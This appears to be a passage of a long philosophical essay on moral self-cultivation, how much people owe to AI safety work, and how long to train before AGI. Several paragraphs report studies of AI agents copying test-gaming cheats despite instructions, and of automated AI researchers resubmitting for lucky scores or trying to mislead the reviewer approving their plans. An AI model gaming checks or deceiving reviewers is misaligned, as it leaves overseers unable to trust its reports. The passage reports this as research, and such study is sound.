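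Perhaps a person could rely on a machine's moral judgment instead of cultivating her own. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reveal, a superintelligence would find them more reliably than people do, so people could hand over many of their investigations and decisions to it. Someone who spends decades becoming wise might then be developing a skill that machines will soon make largely unnecessary.

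That is persuasive for questions such as how to weigh the interests of future people, which very able philosophers have failed to answer. But much of being good doesn't depend on finding answers. The engineer already knows that she shouldn't shout at her children, and a more accurate proof wouldn't help her keep her temper. She would also need some judgement of her own to describe her situation honestly and to recognise when the advice served somebody else's interests.

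The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of "moral deskilling", in which people lose moral skills because machines now handle the situations in which they used to practise them. If Aristotle was right that people become virtuous through practice, this is a real danger, though a good artificial adviser might also teach those skills patiently. Whether people lost or gained skill would depend a good deal on how designers built the adviser.

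### Whether flawed people can build a good machine

The Confucian claim about roots, applied to the builders, implies that careless or vain people will build something bad. Even someone who cares only about the machine should then put self-cultivation first. Aristotle gave a reason for this in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, where he distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find the means to an end, and villains can have it too. Practical wisdom also requires the right end, and he thought that vice distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing, so a clever but vicious builder would be very good at making the wrong thing.

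In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Vallor makes a modern version of the argument, drawing on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics. She thinks new technologies have made the future so hard to foresee that people can't rely on any fixed set of rules for handling them. They need trained dispositions, which she calls technomoral virtues, and her list of twelve includes honesty, humility, self-control and courage. The young Yudkowsky's clever case for going ahead without full knowledge illustrates why humility belongs on the list.

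Another relevant failing is partiality. The *Great Learning* includes a proverb that a man does not know the wickedness of his own son. An engineer who has spent five years on a system, and owns company shares whose value depends on it, may find its faults equally hard to see.

But the argument supports only as much virtue as the job requires. People of poor character have built excellent bridges, partly because independent inspectors checked the work. An AI's intentions are much harder to inspect than a bridge, which strengthens the case for honest builders but doesn't show that they must be kind in their private lives. Most people will never build an AI, so the argument gives them no reason to put self-cultivation first.

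Builders might also produce something better than themselves, as a mediocre violinist may teach a great one. Bostrom gave a reason to think that a machine's goodness could be steadier than ours. A true friend wants to go on caring about you, so a superintelligence with friendliness as its top goal would have no reason to change that goal. People have competing drives and perhaps no top goal at all, which is why they have to practise being good. His argument assumes a machine with an explicit, clearly identified goal, but developers shape today's language models by training them on examples. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how good and steady these models are.

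#### Goodness learned from a book

Del Pinal and colleagues, who found the conflict between virtue and obedience in AI models, also studied how far good conduct spreads from a few examples. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they started with a small model that had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of 240 test requests. As in their other study, a language model rewrote sample answers to fit each constitution, but this time they used four, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, Aristotelian virtue and subordination to people.

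They then trained copies of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The rewritten answers covered every kind of harmful request for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the same 240 requests after training.

| Constitution | All kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
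|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Duty | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequences | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordination | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Training on one topic also affected the models' behavior on others. The researchers removed any example about misinformation from the illegal-acts set, yet the duty-based model trained on that set gave harmful answers to only 15.2 percent of requests for misinformation, down from 90.7 percent. The models' professed views changed too. After training on consequentialist refusals of all kinds, a model agreed with 82 percent of a set of utilitarian statements, up from 61 percent, and its agreement with statements about duty fell from 63 to 13 percent.

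This supports the view that a machine can surpass its makers, because its conduct came from a text. Engineers who lack Aristotle's virtues can still train a model on principles drawn from his book. However, the test mostly measured whether a model refuses to help with things like weapons and harassment, and nearly all engineers would refuse too. A model can also endorse a statement about courage without being brave. Bad behaviour spreads in the same way. Del Pinal and colleagues took their idea from earlier experiments in which narrow training on bad examples made models behave badly in general, so a careless builder's small mistake may have broad effects.

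#### Good alone, bad in company

Aristotle required a virtuous person's character to be firm and unchanging, and many AI models do badly by that standard. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, so correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

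When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The written rule was the same throughout. According to the *Great Learning*, people ignored tyrants' orders when the tyrants' own practices contradicted them. The agents seem to have similarly ignored the rule when accepted practice contradicted it.

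Disapproval prevented less cheating than one would hope. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better, as long as the record had not already labelled the cheat as accepted. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

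The habit mostly stayed within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that began with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. A machine's character may be easier to repair than a person's in this respect, because a person can't shed a bad habit by handing their notes to a fresh copy.

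Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better than the other models. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A present-day system can therefore stay honest under this kind of pressure. But Vaid notes that another team, using a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. He also didn't test human programmers for comparison, and many of them might have copied the cheat too, so his results don't show whether the agents were better or worse than their makers.

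They do support the argument about careless builders. One sentence in the instructions, saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, led 30 of 68 agents to cheat on their own. People had to write that sentence and approve a check that accepted bad work. A builder who tested these agents only one at a time would have had fairly good results to show her employer but would have learned little about how they behave in a team.

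#### Makers who cheat

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a maker can improve on itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to harmful requests. Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the researcher tried again, for up to two days. The researcher could not copy answers from a more capable model.

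The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the artificial researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had worked on. The AI had an advantage, though, because it could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas.

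In a further trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent in an automated audit of its behaviour. That was most of the way to the 72 percent scored by the released version, which had Anthropic's full training.

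A monitor found the artificial researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve its plan. The models they worked on still became more honest, because the researchers could not mark their own work. Good checks can therefore make up for some of the makers' faults, as they do in bridge building.

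But people had chosen the ten faults and designed the tests. Chen and colleagues note that a new or rare fault may have no test, which would leave an artificial researcher with no goal to work toward. They also say their researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Where there is no good test, somebody has to suspect a problem, look for it, and report it even when the company would rather launch. Honesty and humility matter most in the people who do this work, and a project can probably survive a good deal of vanity in everyone else.

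### How long to train

Most kinds of self-cultivation also make people more useful, and for someone who wants to help with AI the practical question is how long to prepare. Suppose a student has T years until her work stops making a difference, perhaps because AI systems can do it better. She trains for s years and works for the rest. Without training she produces one unit of good a year, and each year of training adds half a unit to her yearly output. In total she produces

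(T − s)(1 + 0.5s).

A little more training adds 0.5 × (T − s) over the years that remain, but it costs her the output she could already be producing, 1 + 0.5s. The two are equal when

s = (T − 2)/2.

If T is 10, she should train for 4 years and then work for 6 years at 3 units a year. She produces 18 units that way, compared with 10 if she starts work at once. If T is 2, she should not train at all.

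The figures are invented, but some students have made this sort of calculation about their own lives. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above the human level, might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in his university's AI safety club, sympathised. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at college is a year subtracted from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away, and full automation of the economy five or six.

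Jurković correctly counts the year of work a student loses by staying in college, but he leaves out how much that year adds to her later output. Suppose a student had two years of her degree left in 2025, and studying would raise her output steadily from one unit a year to two by the time she finished. With a deadline six years away, finishing the degree gives 4 × 2 = 8 units, and leaving at once gives 6. With a deadline four years away, both give 4 units, and she would do best to study for one more year. So even on his own forecasts, many students should have stayed a little longer.

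The answer changes if people learn at work. Suppose each year of work adds a quarter of a unit to the student's yearly output, half as much as a year of study. The best period of study falls to (T − 4)/3 years, which is two years if T is 10, eight months if T is 6, and zero if T is 4. With a six-year deadline, the student produces 10.5 units if she leaves at once, slightly more than the 10 units if she finishes her degree. A job that teaches her something, as Blair's may well do, is therefore much easier to defend than one that only uses what she already knows.

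Nobody knows the deadline, and uncertainty generally favours staying in training. In the simpler model, suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away. Training for four years then gives an expected 9 units, because she has a 50 percent chance of producing 18 and otherwise produces nothing. Starting at once gives an expected 6. Four years of training remains the best plan until the chance of the short deadline rises above 75 percent, because a long career allows so much more useful work that it is worth preparing for even when it is the less likely outcome.

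Some of the advice against leaving assumed that AGI was far off. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Landymore also quotes, called it extremely unlikely that AGI would arrive within five years and pointed to unsolved problems such as reasoning errors. His confidence looks misplaced after AI's mathematical results in 2026. A better argument for staying is that most employers will still be hiring next year, while a student who leaves can return to her studies only if she has kept her place. But if the most important decisions about AI are only a year or two away, the chance to influence them may be harder to recover than a place at university.

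She should also ask which skill the deadline applies to. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI agents doing the research cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150, and starting from a human idea did not improve the AI's results. Learning to invent training methods for well-understood faults may already be a poor use of four years. The ability to notice faults that nobody has described, or to tell an employer unwelcome things, will probably stay useful for longer.

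### Cultivation for its own sake

In July 2025 the investor Paul Graham advised students not to leave college for a startup, because there would be other startups but they could never get their college years back. His advice makes most sense if those years are worth having for themselves. The model can include this by adding c units for each year of cultivation, whatever it does for her work. The best period of training then becomes

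s = (T − 2)/2 + c.

When c is 1, a year of cultivation is worth as much in itself as a year of untrained work. A student with ten years left should then train for five of them, and one with only two years left should train for one, although this cuts her output from 2 units to 1.5. Someone who expects the world to end soon may therefore have a reason to stay at university. If she will get no other chance to understand Greek tragedy, the short deadline is a reason to read it now.

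This version still misrepresents Aristotle and the Confucians, because it treats cultivation as something people do before work and then stop. If character comes from practice, the working years shape it too, for better or worse. An engineer who spends ten years hiding bad results to keep a project on schedule is practising dishonesty, and will probably become more dishonest, even if she plans to work on her character afterwards.

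The same difficulty applies to the hope that success would leave people more time to improve themselves. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence could make possible lives of play, relationships and personal growth, in which people live closer to their ideals. If people lived for 1,400 years, as in his later model, ten years of neglect would be less than one percent of a life. But people would certainly lose the ten years and might never get the extra centuries, and those with only 40 years left would be giving up a quarter of them. The delay is easiest to accept for abilities that can be learned later, such as playing the cello. It is much harder to accept for honesty, because people who put it off would still be acting honestly or dishonestly in the meantime.

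Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a different doubt, about what cultivation would be for once technology has solved the practical problems. If a drug can make people fit and a machine can put knowledge directly into their brains, they no longer need to exercise or study. They could still choose to do both under rules that forbid the shortcuts, just as golfers don't carry the ball to the hole. That would probably preserve much of the enjoyment. But they might lack chances to practise some virtues, since it is hard to be generous when nobody needs anything or brave when nothing is dangerous.

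A superintelligence might also offer the short-tempered engineer a pill for patience. Bostrom included fine control of mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies a superintelligence could develop. A Kantian may say that patience from a pill isn't her achievement, and Aristotle might doubt that it was a virtue. Her children would probably want her to take it. But if the pill arrives only when they are forty, they will have grown up with a mother who shouted at them, so she still has a good reason to work on her temper now.

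## How far personal ends may be kept

The short-tempered engineer can work on her patience without leaving her job, but a professional violinist who practises five hours a day has a harder choice. Suppose that building a well-intentioned AI is the most valuable thing anyone could work on, and that she has a mathematics degree, would be useful to the project, and would have to give up the violin to join it. She doesn't think her concerts matter more than humanity's survival, but she wants to know whether she may keep playing anyway. A parent or a keen gardener could ask the same thing.

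### The case for giving up the violin

Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gave the best-known argument against keeping personal ends. He was writing while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though her clothes will get muddy. Singer thought it made no moral difference if the child was ten thousand miles away, or if millions of other people could also help. He concluded that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, and should hold back only where overwork would make them less effective.

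He also offered a weaker principle, on which people must prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought this condemned buying new clothes to look well dressed while others starve. It is much less clear that it condemns playing the violin. The strong principle requires her to weigh her music against the harm that her work on AI might prevent, which will probably outweigh it, while the weak one requires her to show only that a life in music is morally significant, and most people would agree that it is. The pond case also supports the weak principle better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out, everyone agrees that a rescuer should muddy their clothes to save the child, but people would disagree about whether a rescuer must give up both legs. Giving up a vocation is more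 like the second sacrifice than the first.

The violinist may answer that there is obviously a limit to what morality can require. Shelly Kagan thinks this limit needs a defence, and in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) he complained that nearly all philosophers accept it but hardly any defend it. A good defence would have to explain why the violinist may keep her music, why she must still save the child in the pond, and why she may give up her music if she chooses. Kagan found that the usual explanations fail on at least one of these points.

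One explanation Kagan examined came from Thomas Nagel. Nagel had argued that everyone has a reason to want a person's headache to stop, but that if the person badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, others have little or no reason to want him to practise. On this view, he may practise when his own reason outweighs the general good. Kagan replied that a pianist who then gave up the piano to help others would be acting against the stronger reason, so it is hard to see how he could be free to do so. David Heyd held that personal and general reasons can't be compared in strength, which leaves people free to act on either. But then nobody would have to save a drowning child, even if the rescue required no sacrifice.

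In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan went on to reject several versions of the idea that a sacrifice can be too great for morality to require. His challenge is fair, but it assumes that everyone accepts a duty to promote the good, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would limit that duty. The violinist may be more certain that she can keep her violin than she is of any general duty to promote the good, and it wouldn't be unreasonable for her to revise the duty. Kagan dismisses this sort of reply as "intuition mongering", but Singer's argument also starts from an intuition, the one about the pond.

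Some defenders of the demanding view say it is milder in practice than it sounds, because exhausted people do bad work and people usually know more about what is good for their own families than about what is good for strangers. An engineer might well think more clearly on Monday if she played quartets on Sunday. But on this view, she may play only as much as improves her engineering, and she would have to take a pill instead if it refreshed her faster.

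### Integrity, sainthood and latitude

In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons, who could take a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job, so George could slow the work by accepting. Williams thought it "absurd" to require George to set aside the commitments that define who he is whenever doing so would produce a better result. Someone who fears advanced AI and is offered a job at a company racing to build it is in a similar position.

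George, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, surely thinks that taking the job would be wrong, and not just that he is free to turn it down. The violinist, however, sees nothing wrong with building a good AI and would simply rather play. Williams's argument still helps her if the violin is so central to her life that she would hardly know who she was without it. It helps a gardener less if he would only lose his Saturdays in the garden. He would be the same man without them, but most people think he may keep at least some of them.

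Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints" (1982) has more to offer the gardener. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person has no time to read novels or learn the oboe. No single interest of this kind matters a great deal, but a life without any of them seems strangely barren, and Wolf was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She concluded that people can have good reasons not to be as morally good as they could be, not that morality demands less than Singer thought. Singer could accept her description of the saint and reply that saving lives matters more than being interesting company. But if Wolf is right, proving that the AI project is the *morally* best use of the violinist's time doesn't prove that she has most reason to join it.

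Kant's duty to help others gives the violinist more room than Singer's does, because it allows latitude in how much she does and when. It mainly requires her to adopt the happiness of others as an end, so she could fulfil it by teaching poor children for free, without ever working on AI. She could do little this year and more next year. She keeps this latitude even if one way of helping does a million times more good than the others, so Kant protects her personal ends better than most philosophers do.

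Latitude about how much to help may protect her too well, because she could refuse to press a button that would save somebody's life on the grounds that she had helped plenty of people last month. Some Kantians answer that a person who won't help even when it requires almost no sacrifice hasn't really adopted others' happiness as an end. That seems right, but it means that she is excused on other occasions because of what she would have to sacrifice, and they still have to say how much sacrifice is enough.

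### Scheffler's multiplier

Samuel Scheffler proposed a rule that takes cost into account directly. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a revised edition of a book from the early 1980s, defends an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own ends more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Let P be what an end is worth to the person who has it, G the good that others lose if she keeps it, and M a multiplier greater than 1. She may keep the end as long as

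G ≤ M × P.

Suppose the violin is worth 10 to her and M is 10, so that the limit is 100. She may refuse to give it up for a good of 50, although that is five times what it is worth to her, but she must give it up for a good of 10,000. She is also free to give it up for the good of 50, since a prerogative permits people to favour themselves but doesn't require them to. The rule also requires her to wade into the pond, because clean clothes are worth very little. It therefore gives all three verdicts Kagan wanted. Scheffler justified it by arguing that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value, and that morality should reflect this. Kagan didn't think this justification was good enough.

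Choosing M is difficult even when the stakes are fairly ordinary. Suppose her violin would sell for $5,000, about the price of saving a child with malaria nets, and losing it would be a hundredth as bad for her as losing her life. She may keep it only if M is at least 100. An M of 100 would also allow her to refuse to die to save 99 strangers, which many people would accept. But it would allow her to let a child drown in the pond because saving him would ruin the violin, and hardly anyone would accept that.

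Perhaps rescue is a separate duty. Suppose she is hurrying to make a donation that can't wait and will save two lives, and she sees one child drowning. If her only relevant duty were to do as much good as possible, she should keep walking. Many people think she should stop, so they seem to recognise a duty of immediate rescue that is stronger than the general duty to help. Her duty to give up her violin for the nets would then be weaker than her duty to give it up for the child in the pond. For most people the AI project is more like the nets, because they can't see the people they might save and many others could do the work. If so, a single value of M can't cover both kinds of case.

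A parent could also object that the multiplier treats raising a daughter like a hobby, just with a higher value. If bringing her up is worth 1,000 to her mother, an M of 10 means that any good above 10,000 would oblige the mother to leave her. But unlike a hobby, the daughter has a claim to her mother's care. Parents can reasonably miss some bedtimes for important work, but what they owe their children doesn't depend only on how much they would mind leaving them.

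For any fixed M, large enough stakes will exceed M × P. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Andreas Mogensen calculates how large M would have to be. He starts from Bostrom's claim that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, which assumes 10¹⁶ future people. A person may refuse to die for a slightly larger reduction only if she counts her own life more than 100 million times as much as a stranger's. On Bostrom's less conservative estimates, which allow for people spreading to the stars, she would need an M of more than 10²⁰ to refuse to die for a reduction far too small to notice.

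Mogensen shows that if a prerogative works by multiplication, an M large enough to protect her violin from the demands of the far future also permits her to be grotesquely selfish in the present. The same M applies to ordinary rescues, where it means that nobody has to run a risk of death greater than n/M to save n people for certain. With M at 10²⁰, nobody would have to run a risk of more than about one in 12 billion to save all eight billion people now alive. If driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, she could refuse to drive more than about 70 yards to save everyone on Earth.

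### Whether high stakes create a duty

One might conclude from this that Scheffler's rule is faulty, or that people really do have a duty to give way when the stakes are high enough. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue for such a duty:

1. When a great deal of good is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and people's permissions to favour themselves are comparatively minor, they ought to choose one of the best options.
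2. The most important decisions that people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose one of the best options.

If Greaves and MacAskill's claim about value is also correct, the best options are those that are best for the far future. They support their first premise with the example of wartime, when people plausibly lose their usual permission to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger. A violinist in London in 1940 could hardly have justified turning down war work to practise. Greaves and MacAskill apply the argument mainly to donors and people choosing careers. They say these choices may involve some sacrifice, but far less than a person might always be entitled to refuse.

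The argument is persuasive for someone who has already set aside $1,000 for charity, since she gives up little by switching charities. For the violinist, its force depends on what "comparatively minor" means. If it means minor compared with the stakes, then with 10¹⁶ future people every permission is minor, and the condition excludes hardly anything. If it means minor in an ordinary human life, the argument doesn't apply to someone who would lose the thing she has built her life around. Greaves and MacAskill remark that their first premise is very similar to Singer's weaker principle, and it has the same ambiguity.

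In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen thinks the first premise is false. He borrows an example from T. M. Scanlon in which Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is getting painful shocks. The staff can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think they should free him however many viewers are watching. Yet if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would make the interruption worse overall than an hour of Jones's pain. So an enormous amount of good can be at stake without anyone having a duty to bring it about.

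Extinction is a much graver harm than missing a football match, but any one project gives each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, and someone might say that tiny chances, like small pleasures, can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. Surely at least some people in his position had to fight, and the natural explanation is that so much was at stake. Another explanation is that other men were risking their lives, and it would have been unfair to enjoy their protection without taking a turn. The violinist isn't exploiting anyone in this way, because other violinists haven't been called up.

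Charlotte Unruh goes further in "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best" (2025), a chapter that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell quotes and disputes in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. She holds that people must help others often enough, but have no general duty to choose what is best for others, even when doing so would require little sacrifice. On this view, the violinist doesn't need a permission that exempts her from a duty to make the future go best, because there is no such duty. If she gives generously to flood victims, she has done her part. She could also have done it in many other ways, such as saving resources for the future.

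Chappell objects with the example of a man who has his finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. He doesn't press it, and explains that doing so wouldn't advance music, the cause he is personally committed to. In a variant, he also has a button that supports the arts, and only the first button he presses will work. Some people might let him choose the arts over saving one life, but hardly anyone would if the alternative were preventing a genocide.

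Chappell is right about the buttons, and Unruh's view needs an exception for help that requires no sacrifice. But pressing one button instead of another is very different from giving up twenty years of music. The story shows that the amount of good at stake should affect which of two equally easy things people do, but not how much they must give up. Chappell also says that good people want to act well, not just do what duty requires. He may be right that the violinist would act better by joining the project. Joining would then be admirable, but she could decline without wronging anybody.

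### A limit on what one life can owe

A cap on total lifetime sacrifice avoids the problem with multiplication. Let C be the most that morality can require of a person over her whole life. If giving up the violin would be a sacrifice of 10 and C is 4, she need not give it up, even for the sake of 10¹⁶ people, because C doesn't depend on the size of the future. She might still have to give away a tenth of her income, or spend two evenings a week checking safety tests, until her sacrifices added up to 4. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be such a cap, but add that most people in rich countries are far below it, which is surely correct. A violinist who has sacrificed nothing so far can't use the cap to justify refusing to give up an evening a week.

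A strict cap has absurd results in some cases. A woman who has already given her 4 units would be free to walk past the drowning child. Someone who could certainly prevent human extinction by giving 4.1 units would be free to refuse. So the cap has to allow exceptions for rescues that require little sacrifice and for cases in which the fate of humanity depends on one person. These exceptions probably don't require her to give up the violin, because that wouldn't be a small sacrifice and the fate of humanity doesn't depend on her alone.

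It is tempting to think that a cap is unnecessary, and that the demands on each person are high only because most other people do nothing. That is plausible for world poverty, since modest gifts from everyone who could afford them would go a long way. Mogensen argues that it fails for the far future. He uses a model of saving that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, in which everyone within a generation is equally rich and every generation does its share. Let r be the yearly return on savings, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The best share of output to save is then roughly

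(r − δ)/(η × r).

If r is 4 percent, δ is 0.1 percent and η is 1, people should save 97.5 percent of everything they produce. Raising η to 2 lowers this to about 49 percent, but it also makes the claims of today's poor much stronger. Someone who spends $36,000 a year would then have to give up as much as half of it to keep a person who lives on $360 from losing 1 percent of that.

The model is crude, and some economists object that it leaves out technical progress that happens regardless of saving, which would make the required saving rate much lower. But the demand in the model comes from the many people who live later, since nobody in it is poorer than her neighbours or shirking. Each generation in turn would have to hand on nearly all of what it produced, however rich it became. This seems a good reason to think there is some limit on what later people can claim from any one generation.

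The wartime comparison is more persuasive if the emergency will end. Suppose that AI is dangerous for five years and reasonably safe afterwards. A violinist who spends those years on the project gives up an eighth of a forty-year career, a loss of 1.25 on the scale above and well under a cap of 4. She may lose more than that, because her technique will deteriorate and a younger player will have her seat in the orchestra. A father who joins when his child is three will finish when the child is eight. The five years may also become ten if the danger lasts longer than expected. Someone who agrees to serve for a fixed term is better protected than someone who agrees to serve until the danger is over.

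### Hurting people for the sake of one's own ends

Kagan also objected that Scheffler's prerogative would permit people to harm others as well as to leave them without help. Suppose a seat in an orchestra is worth 10 to the violinist, and she can get it only by breaking her rival's wrist, a loss of 50 to him. With M at 10, her limit is 100, so the rule lets her break it. Raising M to protect her from the claims of people in the far future makes this problem worse, because a large enough M would let her kill him.

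Ordinary morality rules this out with what Scheffler calls agent-centred restrictions, which forbid certain acts even when they would have the best results. But Scheffler accepts prerogatives and rejects restrictions, as Jonathan Bennett explains in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*. In a later essay, included in the 1994 edition, Scheffler replied that a prerogative could cover declining to help but not doing harm. This wouldn't bring restrictions back, because a restriction would stop her from breaking one wrist even to prevent five other people from breaking theirs, whereas the narrower prerogative stops her only from doing harm that makes things worse overall.

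The reply gives the right answer about the wrist, but it is harder to reconcile with Scheffler's reason for the prerogative, which was that people care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would. The violinist cares just as much about the orchestra seat when getting it requires violence. To exclude that case, Scheffler needs the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which he had hoped not to treat as fundamental. Most people accept the distinction anyway, so they can allow the violinist to keep playing but not to hurt anybody. The narrower prerogative does less to justify people in pursuing projects that may be dangerous.

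### When the project is a person's own

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recalls that much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on artificial intelligence, and that later in the decade he began to doubt it was wise. His doubts spread to science and technology in general, because deeper knowledge gives small groups more power to do damage. He describes the conflict as sometimes "gut-wrenching", since science was "a core part of my identity" and not just a career. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his book on neural networks offline. These steps seemed short-sighted to him without a thorough look at the underlying questions, which he set out to take in a long essay.

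At worst, a musician who stays out of AI fails to help. Nielsen was afraid that his work was doing harm. If he was right, the prerogative that protects the musician wouldn't have protected him, however much he loved science. Williams's point about integrity is also complicated in his case, because giving up science would have meant losing a large part of who he was, while carrying on meant living with the worry that his work might be a grave mistake. Perhaps that is why he found the question so hard to settle. His is only one account, but it shows that devotion to a technical project can be as deep as devotion to music or a family.

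Building a good AI can be a personal end in this sense. Some engineers love the problems, made their closest friends at work, and would do the job for half the pay. They don't need a prerogative, because what they want to do also seems to be what would do the most good. But relying on this is risky, because someone who can't imagine doing anything else will easily believe that her work is what the world most needs, and will struggle to notice when that stops being true.

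An engineer who doesn't love the work may instead be living inauthentically. Stefan Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* describes a Zen teacher, Leah, who lectures on meditation and runs retreats, although she finds sitting and breathing tedious and would rather be a dancer. Her life is inauthentic, he says, because she arranges it around something whose value she doesn't really appreciate. He thinks that people who cared as much about the far future as about the present would be in a similar position. Lives in a million years will probably contain friendships and arts that nobody can now imagine, so nobody can properly appreciate what makes them good. He also argues that helping such people gives less meaning to one's own life than helping people alive now. He accepts that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do, but he denies that it should nearly always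 come first.

His argument doesn't apply to an engineer who works on AI because she wants her own children to grow up. Even when it does apply, inauthenticity may not matter very much. A night nurse who feels nothing for her patients still keeps them alive, and they would rather have her there than at a dance class. Leah's unhappiness is bad for her, and it seems reasonable to count it, under Scheffler's rule or under a cap, but it would take a great deal of it to outweigh somebody else's life.

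Someone whose only end is the AI project gives up novels and Sunday quartets. She also has nothing else to live for if the project fails, or if she comes to believe, as Nielsen did about his own work, that it may be dangerous. This gives her a strong motive not to look too closely at the evidence. An engineer who still plays in a quartet and has a daughter to collect from school can more easily tell her employer that the launch should wait.

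## From a priority for humanity to a duty for one person

The violinist needs permission to keep playing only if she has a duty to join the AI project. She may seem to have that duty if the project is the most important thing humanity could do. Aristotle can seem to support this view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that it is worthwhile to secure the good of one person, but "finer and more godlike" to secure the good of a nation or a city.

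In this remark, Aristotle ranks the good of a city above the good of one person, but he doesn't say who should pursue it. He was introducing politics, which he thought had a wider aim than strategy or rhetoric because it uses both and determines what citizens should learn. If the lawgivers do this well, a few people will study strategy and the rest will do other things, such as making pots, which can also serve the good of the city.

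Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian librarian who died in 1903, thought humanity had a single "common task", which was to use science to bring all the dead physically back to life. In extracts published in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, he called taking part "the duty of all, without exception". This includes even people who can't work, because the task involves giving them the abilities they lack. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he also thought people had no right to set themselves any other goal, so the violinist could not have kept her music as a separate goal.

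Fedorov's reasons for including everyone don't carry over to AI. He thought the living owe resurrection to their own dead parents, and that nobody can replace kin the way another person can replace a comrade or a teammate. He also wanted the task to end people's estrangement from one another, so a resurrection that half of humanity had ignored would have failed at part of its purpose. The work was also extraordinarily broad, taking in farming, sanitation, and control of the weather and even the Earth's movement. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces this breadth to his concern with the famines of the late nineteenth century. Everybody was to become a researcher, and a peasant could take part without leaving his village. But if 5,000 people built a well-intentioned AI, it would be no worse for having been built without everyone else's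 help.

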